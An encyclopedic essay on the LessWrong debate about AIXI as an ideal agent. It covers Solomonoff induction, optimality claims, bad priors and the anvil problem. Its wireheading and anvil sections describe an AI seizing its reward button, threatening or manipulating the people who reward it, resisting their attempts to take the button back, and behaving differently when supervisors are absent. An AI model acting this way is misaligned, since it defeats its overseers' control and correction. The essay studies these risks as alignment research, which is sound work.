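# The debate over AIXI as a model of agency on LessWrong, 2008 to 2016

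## What AIXI is and why it was proposed as an ideal agent

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction, with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The agent starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings. It receives observations and numerical rewards, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but once a few conventions are fixed, a one-line formula determines what the agent does in any situation. Between 2008 and 2016, writers on the blog Overcoming Bias, and then on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence (AI) that grew out of it in 2009, argued over whether AIXI is the right ideal for thinking about advanced AI. Researchers at or near the Machine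 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, also took part in the debate.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) began by complaining that nobody had yet defined the problem of AI. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial because a machine could search the whole game, but driving a car would not be, because nobody has stated precisely what problem a driver solves. Decision theory gives a precise answer for an agent that knows the probability of each response its environment could make to each action. Real agents do not know these probabilities, and AIXI is Hutter's proposal for what to use instead.

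### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory, first published in 1964, concerns prediction alone. Someone has seen the beginning of a sequence of symbols and wants the probability of each possible next symbol. Solomonoff's method treats every computer program that would print a sequence with this beginning as a hypothesis about the source. A program of ℓ bits receives the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The total weight behind a string x is its universal prior probability:

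ξ(x) = Σ (over programs p for which U prints x and perhaps more) 2^(−ℓ(p))

The theory measures program length in the language of a universal Turing machine U, called the reference machine. The prior of a string x is the probability that U's output begins with x when coin flips supply its program. The probability that a string continues in a particular way is the prior of the longer string divided by the prior of the string already seen. This method keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, a rule Hutter traces to Epicurus, and favours the simple ones, in line with Occam's razor.

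Solomonoff proved that this works whenever the true source is computable, even if it is partly random. For binary sequences, the expected squared prediction errors over an infinite run total at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), up to an additive constant, where μ is the true probability distribution and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If that program has 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink to zero. Changing the reference machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, which Hutter treated as minor.

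ξ is a semimeasure rather than a probability measure. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines a semimeasure as an assignment of probabilities to strings in which each string's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. Suppose a string has probability 0.5, its extension by 0 has 0.3 and its extension by 1 has 0.1. The missing 0.1 belongs to programs that print the string and then never print another symbol. Rescaling the probabilities would remove the gap, but AIXI's usual definition leaves it in. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) calls this a technical subtlety of the agent and bases an argument on it.

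### From prediction to action

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what it observes next, so Hutter changed the kind of program that counts as a hypothesis. An environment program reads the agent's first action and outputs a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It then reads the second action and outputs the next percept, and so on. Each percept can depend only on actions the agent has already taken. The theory treats actions as inputs and assigns them no probability, so only the percepts count as evidence for or against a hypothesis. Hutter modeled the agent and environment as two machines that cannot access each other's memory and interact only by exchanging actions and percepts, an assumption that critics came to call the Cartesian boundary.

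Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line. With the range of each operator in parentheses, it is:

aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Here q is an environment program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that, when they read the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the observations o and rewards r from cycle 1 to cycle m. The present cycle is k. For earlier cycles, the actions and percepts are the ones that actually occurred, so any program that would have printed something else is eliminated. AIXI learns only through this elimination. Cycle m is the agent's horizon, the last cycle it considers, and the square bracket contains the total reward from cycle k to cycle m. Each Σ over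 a percept averages over what the environment might send, each max selects the best action at that point, and arg max returns the action itself instead of its value. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the percepts that precede it.

A case with only two environment programs illustrates AIXI's calculation. Environment A has a 3-bit program and gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". Environment B has a 5-bit program and does the reverse. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after normalization. The formula omits this step because dividing every option's expected reward by the same number does not change which option is best. If only the next reward counts, "left" has an expected reward of 0.8 and "right" 0.2, so AIXI goes left. If the reward is 0, A is ruled out, because its program would have output a 1. All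 the weight then passes to B, and AIXI goes right from then on.

With two cycles left, a fixed plan of going left twice has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. AIXI values a first step to the left at 1.8, because it can choose its second step after seeing the first reward. With probability 0.8 it gets 1 in both cycles, and with probability 0.2 it gets 0, learns that it is in B, and gets 1 by switching. In the full theory, AIXI considers infinitely many programs, and a surprising reward leaves many longer ones possible, whereas in this example it leaves only B.

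The definition needs a horizon, among other conventions, because without one total reward can be infinite and comparing actions can break down. Hutter also remarks that an immortal agent can be lazy, since it may lose nothing by putting work off. Later papers often use discounting instead. In Leike's slides *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount function γ(t) with a finite sum multiplies the reward at step t. If γ(t) is 0.9 to the power t, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. AIXI is then the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected discounted reward under the universal mixture of environments.

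### Computability and AIXItl

AIXI is uncomputable because some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can only approximate the weights from below, adding each program once it has produced its output. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that some program makes a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has settled. That was too optimistic for the exact agent, since Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI may be a level higher in the hierarchy of uncomputable problems unless one accepts actions that are only nearly best. Either way, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it is not among its own hypotheses.

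Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits programs to l bits and to t computing steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. A proof search first selects programs that provably never overestimate this reward. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the selected programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter argues that the result is more intelligent, in a sense he defines, than any other agent within the same two limits. Its computation time is of order t · 2^l per cycle, and for l = 100 the factor 2^l is about 10^30. A contributor to the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of mailing-list posts on Hutter's website, described the method as trying every program of a given length and running the best, and doubted that it was a good way to build anything. Cruder approximations can be run in practice. One of them,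 MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a data-compression method with random sampling of possible futures, and by 2011 it had learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

People disagree about how much an unbuildable definition can teach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, defends such definitions in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) by comparing two writers on chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess well. Claude Shannon later described how a machine with enormous computing power could play it perfectly, which made clear what kind of work a practical program would have to do. A commenter called gjm replied that the analogy is too favorable to Solomonoff induction. Shannon's perfect player needs only a finite search, and a reduced version could run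 on hardware of the time, whereas Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation and, according to gjm, any version reduced enough to be realistic would still be useless. gjm added that going from no idea at all to a solution that needs infinite computing power is one of several steps toward a practical solution, and not obviously the largest. The objection to the analogy seems right, though gjm still granted that the theory can offer insight and inspire practical methods.

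### What its authors claimed for AIXI

Hutter claimed to have "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, where "unbiased" means that its design does not depend on which environment it will face. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group at the Swiss institute IDSIA where Hutter did this work, also presented AIXI as theoretically optimal. Such claims rely on several different notions of optimality.

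*Universal optimality* is the most ambitious of Hutter's notions of optimality. He calls an agent universal if it is independent of the environment and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. It is universally optimal if no other program can solve or learn in significantly fewer interaction cycles. In the paper, Hutter expects AIXI to be universally optimal but does not prove it.

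*Maximal intelligence* means ranking highest among policies, where one policy counts as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the universal prior is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI ranks highest by definition, since it maximizes this expected reward. Hutter and his student Shane Legg later turned the idea into a score. In Leike's formulation, a policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is the sum, over all environments, of its value in each environment times that environment's prior weight.

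Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

A *self-optimizing* agent is one whose average reward approaches, over a long enough life, the average that an agent with full knowledge of the environment would earn. No agent can do this in all computable environments, because in some of them a wrong first step permanently lowers the reward available, and the agent has no way to know beforehand which step is wrong. Hutter therefore required self-optimization only where it is possible, and proved that a variant of AIXI achieves it in restricted classes of environments, such as those in which the agent can recover from any mistake. The more general optimality claims lost much of their standing when *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much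 they depend on the choice of reference machine and how little Pareto optimality rules out.

### The setting of the debate

In April 2002 Hutter himself described AIXI to its future critics on the everything-list, a mailing list about the hypothesis that all possible universes exist, and asked for discussion. Wei Dai's reply, *Re: decision theory papers* (2002), quotes the message. Dai later proposed updateless decision theory, one of the rivals to AIXI's way of choosing. In 2003, on another list devoted to general AI, Yudkowsky announced a fair and physically realizable challenge, scored purely by reward, that AIXItl must fail and a human could pass. Legg guessed that it would involve Gödel's unprovable sentences, but Yudkowsky answered that AIXItl would do at least as well as people on those. The challenge was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever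 the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. AIXItl plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Identical programs in identical positions make the same move, so a player who understands this can cooperate and expect cooperation back. AIXItl cannot reason this way because its copy is too large to be one of its own hypotheses, and it treats its action as a free input that gives no evidence about the other player's move, so it defects. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, did not believe that such a problem existed.

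The argument moved with Yudkowsky to Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 to LessWrong. The main critics there were Yudkowsky, Dai and, later, two MIRI writers, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares. AIXI's defenders were mostly commenters, while Hutter and his colleagues answered in academic papers. The critics respected AIXI. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) credits it with adding rigour to the whole discussion, and in the comments on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) Soares put his objection mildly: "this model doesn't quite capture what I'm looking for". AIXI's exactness was particularly useful to people who feared that a powerful AI might go wrong. Yudkowsky had complained in 2003 that whenever he found a flaw in someone's informal plan for a safe machine, the designer would appeal to some feature still to be added. AIXI is completely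 defined by its equation, so a critic can work out what it would do.

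## Wireheading and the choice of prior

AIXI's equation leaves the designer to supply a source of rewards and choose a reference machine. Hutter presented the agent as otherwise almost free of parameters. Either choice can defeat the designer's purpose, since AIXI may take control of the source of its rewards, and with a badly chosen reference machine it may never try the actions that would earn them.

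### Control of the reward signal

A machine wireheads when it obtains reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Rats did something similar in experiments of the 1950s, repeatedly pressing a lever that stimulated their brains' reward circuits, even in preference to eating. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would wirehead and therefore not do what its users were trying to train it to do. A LessWrong wiki entry by AlexMennen (2013) traces the argument to a January 2005 message on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology.

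Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever AIXI does good work. AIXI is defined to maximize the sum of the rewards it receives, and the person's approval is not part of that sum. While AIXI knows little, working is the best way to get the button pressed. Once it has learned how the button is wired, the programs that fit its experience also predict what would happen if something else held the button down. AIXI would then expect the maximum reward at every step from a plan that gave it permanent control of the button. If the person might take the button back, the best plan may include preventing that.

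In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, or hack into its reward feedback directly if there was nobody to manipulate. He thought AIXI would probably resist direct hacking because it was unlikely to help the agent's long-term survival, much as most people stay away from hard drugs. In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying so and described these as mainly open questions.

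### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives agents modeled on AIXI the means to rewrite their own inputs. The environment consists of an inner environment, which represents the world proper, and a "delusion box" that the inner environment's outputs pass through before they reach the agent. One part of each action affects the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but it will apply any transformation the agent specifies. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists and has to discover it by exploring.

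Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but maximize different quantities.

The *reward-seeking* agent, of which AIXI is a special case, programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does so by the time it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

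A *goal-seeking* agent receives a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves that value. The box can display those observations. If the goal takes ten steps to reach in the world and three through the box, the agent will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/128, so a 1% chance is enough.

The *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point for each input it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce a predictable sequence.

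Only the *knowledge-seeking* agent has no lasting use for the delusion box. It seeks observations that rule out as many environment programs as possible, and an observation it has written itself rules out no programs for the inner environment.

The reward-seeker can overwrite the reward number and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it can still perceive its environment. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, which blinds them. The reward-seeker's intact perception weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs. People avoid hard drugs largely because drugs ruin their ability to look after themselves, and the reward-seeker keeps that ability in full.

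In the second half of the paper the agent can die, because its code now sits inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast outside device executes whatever the code currently is. Ring and Orseau define a survival agent that gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a reward-seeker whose code can change only into that of a "simpleton", an agent that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0. The reward-seeker can have the box report 1 as long as its code is intact, but gets 0 if the code has changed. Its utility function is therefore the same as the survival agent's, and it behaves the same way if the two have the same horizon. Once the reward signal is at its maximum, only the agent's survival affects the total. Concern for survival is thus compatible with tampering and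 even follows from it, although Hutter expected such concern to keep AIXI away from its reward wiring.

The equivalence applies only to agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to approach the same behaviour, and they label their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs. They conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. It resists the delusion box, but a designer who wanted it to cure a disease would get an agent that runs the most informative experiments, even if they don't help find a cure.

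An agent can have an incentive to wirehead without infinite computing power or a universal prior. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) use partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice with incomplete information, to derive conditions under which controlling the reward channel is strictly better for the agent than doing the task.

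### Proposed remedies for wireheading

One remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its inputs. Hibbard's 2012 paper gave examples of such agents choosing not to delude themselves, and his 2013 note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, defends the approach. The agent infers its environment from its history, then computes utility from the state of that inferred environment. If utility is the number of healthy patients in a hospital, an agent that understands the delusion box can predict that reprogramming it would change the reported number but not the patients' health, and so would not increase utility.

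Such a utility function is hard to write for an agent like AIXI, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. One may represent the world as atoms, another as quantum fields or a grid of cells, and the designer does not know where in any of them to look for a patient. The programs have only the percepts they print in common. Yudkowsky made this point in 2012 and posed a small version of the problem in the Game of Life, a simple grid universe in which certain patterns, called gliders, travel across the board. He wrote that nobody could specify an agent, even one with unlimited computing power, that would learn the laws of such a universe for itself and still aim at making gliders rather than making its sensors report gliders. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger called AIXI's concern with its inputs alone "preference solipsism". A commenter on LessWrong added that a designer who specifies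 utility over environments still has to say which combinations of environment and action contain a delusion box, and that this restates the original problem.

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should learn its values. Dewey's value learner considers many possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed, and takes the action with the highest utility averaged over all of them. It treats observations, including anything a teacher does, as evidence about what is valuable, not as valuable in themselves. Welch (2011), writing in an internet newsgroup, agreed with Dewey that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximizer would wirehead, but objected that any working version of Dewey's agents would also have to be a reward maximizer. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that a reward learner can be made to imitate such agents if its designer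 may program the reward function. This argument grants Dewey's point, because a reward function that the designer writes into the agent no longer arrives from outside through a channel the agent can capture. A different weakness of Dewey's proposal is that the designer must supply the rule that links observations to values, and a mistake in that rule would be as serious as a mistake in the reward.

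Hutter, AIXI's inventor, later worked on a remedy of this kind himself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) states that reward learners have an incentive to short-circuit the reward sensor, and that reinforcement learning therefore does not work well for generally intelligent agents. The paper proposes an agent that uses the reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to tamper with the evidence. By 2016, then, Hutter and MIRI appear to have agreed that the incentive exists.

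An anonymous AIXI specialist, who in 2014 also answered Bensinger's arguments about death and hardware damage, accepted that AIXI might well learn that hacking its reward signal brings the most reward, but thought that a designer could manage this. At first, the designer can train AIXI as adults train children, by deceiving it and by giving very low rewards whenever it begins to explore tampering. AIXI is not guaranteed to approach the best behaviour in every environment, and the specialist called this a blessing, because an agent that never tries tampering may never find out how much reward it brings. Versions of AIXI that explore more would be harder to control, and a pessimistic version might be easy to control and still very capable. The specialist believed that such training could in principle work indefinitely but might be very hard to keep up for long.

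The proposal works only if AIXI fails to infer the results of actions it has not tried. AIXI is a very good predictor, and a short program that correctly describes a radio receiver for rewards also predicts how that receiver would respond to a stronger transmitter. Low rewards for clumsy attempts at wireheading would teach AIXI that the designer punishes attempts the designer notices. However, AIXI can remain ignorant of the effects of actions it avoids, and some priors can make that ignorance permanent.

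### Why the reference machine matters more to an agent

Solomonoff induction works with almost any reference machine. A machine V can run every program written for another machine U if it first reads a translator of some fixed length c, in bits. By the invariance theorem, each hypothesis therefore needs at most c more bits on V than on U. Those bits add at most ½ · ln 2 · c to Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error, or about 35 for a 100-bit translator. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data keep correcting a bad prior.

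An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but the proof does not cover actions AIXI never takes, about which it can hold false beliefs forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI in general, by constructing reference machines that make the agent perform very badly.

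The *indifference prior* makes every policy equally good for an AIXI with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The prior is defined by a universal Turing machine whose programs each consist of m extra bits, one for each step, followed by an ordinary environment program. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment program. All 2^m settings of these bits have equal weight, so for any environment in which action 0 gives a reward at some step, there is an equally probable one in which action 1 gives it instead. Experience does not help, since the bit for one step gives no information about the bit for the next. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how its designer breaks ties.

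This machine is contrived because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the designer has to know m when building it. The result fails if AIXI's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. Solomonoff's predictor would also have no useful guarantee for its first m predictions on such a machine.

The *dogmatic prior* is more troubling, because it can hold AIXI to any computable policy that yields reasonably high reward. In one simple example, there are two possible worlds, and "left" gives a reward of 0.1 per step in both. In the true world, "right" gives 1 per step. In the other, a single move to the right leads to a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. AIXI's prior puts 95% of the weight on the second world, and 100 steps remain. The expected reward is 100 × 0.1 = 10 for always going left and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for always going right, so AIXI goes left. It receives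 0.1, as it would in either world, so the weights stay at 95% and 5%. With 99 steps left, the expected rewards are 9.9 and 4.95, and AIXI goes left again. It ends with a total of 10 when it could have had 100, and it never learns which world it was in.

AIXI stays left because the loss it risks by going right is permanent. If going right in the second world lost it only that step's reward, AIXI could try "right" once and return to "left" if the reward was 0. That plan has an expected value of 0.95 × 9.9 + 0.05 × 100, or about 14.4, so AIXI would try "right" immediately.

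The general construction replaces "left" with any computable policy. The designer adds a world that imitates the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the designer can set the weights so that deviating is worth less than any chosen ε. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than about ε. As a result, AIXI can get stuck on a poor slot machine, or guess only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly when random guessing would get half. An agent that considers only the next reward avoids this failure in the sequence task, because the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect it.

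The distortion can also be small when measured in bits. For an ε of about 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only about ten extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. Ten bits would add about 3.5 to the bound on Solomonoff induction's total error, but AIXI can lose nearly all of the available reward.

### The loss of the optimality results

These priors undercut two of the claims that Hutter and Legg had made for AIXI. Legg-Hutter intelligence depends on a universal prior, so it changes with the reference machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence when measured with an ordinary prior. It is just as easy to keep the agent fixed and choose a prior for the test that gives it a low score. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the action that a given AIXI would choose, and 1 forever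 if it starts with any other action. If the prior gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a suitable reference machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores very close to the maximum. AIXI is still the most intelligent policy when measured with its own prior.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the reference machine, but every policy satisfies it. A policy P is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If a policy R does better than P in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Leike and Hutter build an environment that replays this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent does what P would do, and 0 forever otherwise. P does better than R in this environment, which is computable even if P is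 not, because its program needs only a finite history and one action.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They describe their own machines as unnatural, and their theorems do not settle whether an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic AIXI. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, but found that the required probability distribution does not exist. Defining a natural machine as one with a short translator to and from some standard machine still requires choosing the standard machine.

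### Exploration or a better prior

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought these results to LessWrong in 2015. He wrote that he and many others had thought AIXI was ideally smart, except that it was uncomputable. Some readers doubted that the agent in his example was making a mistake, since an agent that really might be one step from hell ought to be careful. Armstrong answered that the choice of programming language alone had made hell probable. Another commenter thought that any language not designed to cause the problem, such as C++, would avoid it. Armstrong shared the intuition but noted that it was not a proof.

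Participants then debated whether an agent should explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter had mentioned BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration to AIXI. Its average performance approaches the best still available to it, whichever reference machine is used. Armstrong hoped for a minimum exploration rate that would work with ordinary priors, and another participant proposed a learning phase in which operators would override the agent's choices.

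One commenter replied that an agent with a sensible prior needs no forced exploration, because it already explores as much as is worthwhile, and that forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore is not enough. A bad prior might put great weight on a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no safe training period could rule out that world. In another example, two theories of physics fit all the evidence, and the experiment that would decide between them destroys the universe if the first is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, which a fixed exploration rate does not take into account.

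The commenter seems to be right about irreversible dangers. An agent that eventually tries everything will eventually try something fatal, and Leike and Hutter noted that BayesExp must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful. Its guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, since an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap where all policies do equally badly. Forced exploration remains reasonable where mistakes are recoverable, as in a video game that restarts. By the commenter's argument, an agent in the open world still needs a prior that is better than merely universal, and nobody in the discussion could define one.

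In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might be dangerous even on a natural reference machine. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws and print data from some place within them. A few of these universes may contain civilizations that last long enough to work out that beings elsewhere make decisions using the universal prior. Such a civilization could arrange for the data at that place to match what a decision-maker has seen. It would keep the program's predictions correct until an important choice came up, and then change the data to steer the choice in its favour.

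This matters only if the manipulated program has a weight comparable to the honest one's. Christiano argues that it might, because an honest program has to use bits to describe where in its universe the decision-maker's data are. A civilization can work out which data streams are likely to influence important decisions and concentrate on those, so its program does not need the same description. Solomonoff's theorem does not rule out the attack, because it limits the total size of the errors but not their timing, and one wrong prediction at the right moment could be enough.

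The argument is informal, and nobody can compute the program lengths it compares. Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the 2025 embeddedness failures paper with Hutter, later changed his mind about the argument. If Christiano is right, avoiding strange programming languages is not enough to make a universal prior safe to act on, because the trouble comes from the simple programs the prior is designed to favour.

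## The anvil problem and the separation of agent from world

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs percepts. A better prior would change only how AIXI weighs these programs. None of them can represent AIXI's own reasoning as a process running on a machine that other things in the world can break. Critics concluded that AIXI might destroy its own hardware, an objection that became known as the anvil problem.

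Yudkowsky raised the anvil problem in 2008, in a comment on Overcoming Bias. Another reader had written that, with enough computing time, people could build a working AI from AIXItl, and Yudkowsky gave three reasons to doubt it. The best known is that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually smash their own hardware with an anvil "just to see what happens", because some hypothesis predicted a reward for it. He argued that they cannot represent the possibility of an outside event changing how they compute, so they cannot understand drugs, let alone suicide. He added that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent always has a chance to recover its losses. The second reason was that a world with enough computing power for AIXItl would also contain other programs of similar size, which AIXItl could not model. The third was that AIXItl has a "magical part", the theorem prover that selects its programs.

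Wyeth later answered the second and third points. AIXI's hypotheses include probabilistic environments, so an approximation can treat whatever is too complex for it as partly random and still predict the rest. The theorem prover is not magic, but it limits the claim made for AIXItl, which outperforms only programs whose good performance can be proved. The remark about winning back losses applies to the self-optimizing theorems. AIXI can still act in a world with irreversible losses, but without the guarantee those theorems provide.

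### The premises of the argument

Written out in steps, the anvil argument is:

1. Every hypothesis AIXI considers takes AIXI's actions as free inputs and returns percepts.
2. So no hypothesis says that an event in the world can change how AIXI chooses its later actions.
3. So AIXI does not expect the destruction of its computer to end its rewards.
4. Some hypothesis promises a high reward for dropping an anvil on that computer.
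5. So AIXI will sooner or later drop the anvil.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from AIXI's definition. Its formula selects every later action up to the horizon by maximization. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* points out that this assumes the agent will keep maximizing, whereas a real machine can malfunction or break. AIXI researchers agree about the definition. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) called the separation of agent and environment reminiscent of dualism in the theory of mind, and problematic in the real world. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen without thinking that the game is running the player's mind.

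Premises 3 and 4 are predictions about behaviour, and premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. A program could print ordinary percepts until the anvil lands, then print a reward of 0 at every later step, regardless of AIXI's actions. If AIXI believed this program, it would still expect to go on choosing actions after the anvil lands, but to earn no reward from them.

The argument depends on premise 3, because AIXI's choice depends on what its leading hypotheses predict for the time after the anvil falls. Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left and earns 0.5 per step, so leaving the anvil alone is worth 50. A strange hypothesis with 1% of the weight predicts a reward of 1 per step after the anvil falls. If the other 99% predicts that rewards will continue as before, dropping the anvil is worth 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.5, and AIXI drops it. If the other 99% predicts zeros, dropping it is worth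 only 1. Wyeth remarked that he had never seen the anvil problem argued very rigorously, and that although nobody can assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, this does not prove that it would destroy itself.

### Bensinger's diagnosis and the patches

Bensinger tried to show that AIXI's leading hypotheses would get death wrong. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Bensinger and an invented defender of AIXI named Xia, traces three defects to the Cartesian boundary. AIXI is an immortalist, because it cannot predict its own death. It is a preference solipsist, because its preferences concern only its inputs. It also has no concept of self-improvement, because it does not recognize that changing its hardware would change how it thinks. Xia proposes repairs, and Bensinger answers each one.

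One proposed repair gives AIXI a scanner that reports the states of the transistors it runs on, so that it can learn how its body works and how its parts relate to its behaviour. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that its future actions will come from correct updating on its present memories. The scanner's readings cannot change that assumption, because it is part of AIXI's equation.

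Another proposed repair is to train AIXI with graded punishments. A supervisor lowers the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, and a little more as it lifts it higher. Xia expects AIXI to generalize from this, since Solomonoff induction generalizes extremely well. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn to predict what its supervisors notice, which leaves out dangers they do not recognize. Small punishments also would not deter an agent that suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, so the expected punishment might have to be as large as all the reward AIXI could otherwise get. AIXI would also see that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and might try the cliff edge when nobody was there. Training would be harder still for a robot that rescues mountain climbers, because it has to work close to cliffs, where a single wrong movement can be fatal.

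Xia also suggests deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death. To do this, the programmers would have to list in advance every sequence of camera images AIXI might see just before dying. A more desperate proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it fears returning there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger expects this false belief either to distort AIXI's other beliefs or to give way as AIXI learns more.

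The last main repair represents death within the hypotheses, either as a special symbol that nothing can follow or as programs that halt. Bensinger accepts that halting is a reasonable picture of death, but argues that AIXI would give it too little weight. After a lifetime of 0s and 1s, a program that prints more of the same is shorter than one with a stopping rule that has never yet applied. Xia counters that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor forecasts 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger answers that a robot's experience before it reaches a cliff is a series of irregular ups and downs, nothing like a countdown, and that every bad spell has so far ended.

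The same dialogue repeats the charge that AIXI will seize its reward button, so critics were claiming both that AIXI would overpower its makers and that it would destroy itself. One sceptic on LessWrong treated the second claim as a reason not to worry about the first, and asked for a mathematical proof that AIXI would do anything evil. Both claims can be true if AIXI learns to guard the button and its wiring, because losing them visibly lowers its reward, but does not learn to guard its processor. The second claim does conflict with the fear that AIXI will fight to avoid being switched off. AIXI would see a reason to fight only if it predicted that switching off its computer would end its rewards, and that prediction would also give it a reason to avoid the anvil.

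### The specialist's reply

The anonymous specialist who thought that training could keep AIXI from tampering with its rewards also rejected the argument about death. The specialist argued that, for an agent that sees only percepts, an end to all observations does not differ in any important way from a fixed observation of "black" or "nothing" with a fixed reward, which can be the worst possible. AIXI already considers every computable version of that outcome. It may not know that an anvil is dangerous before it has evidence, but neither does any other learner, and knowing its own algorithm would not help.

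The specialist treated damage to the chip in the same way. If tampering after step 718 gives action a₁ the effect of a₂, the environment that includes this switch is still computable, so AIXI already has it among its hypotheses. AIXI believes it chose a₁, sees the right arm move instead of the left, and learns that a₁ now moves the right arm. Only uncomputable tampering would defeat AIXI, and that would defeat any computable agent too.

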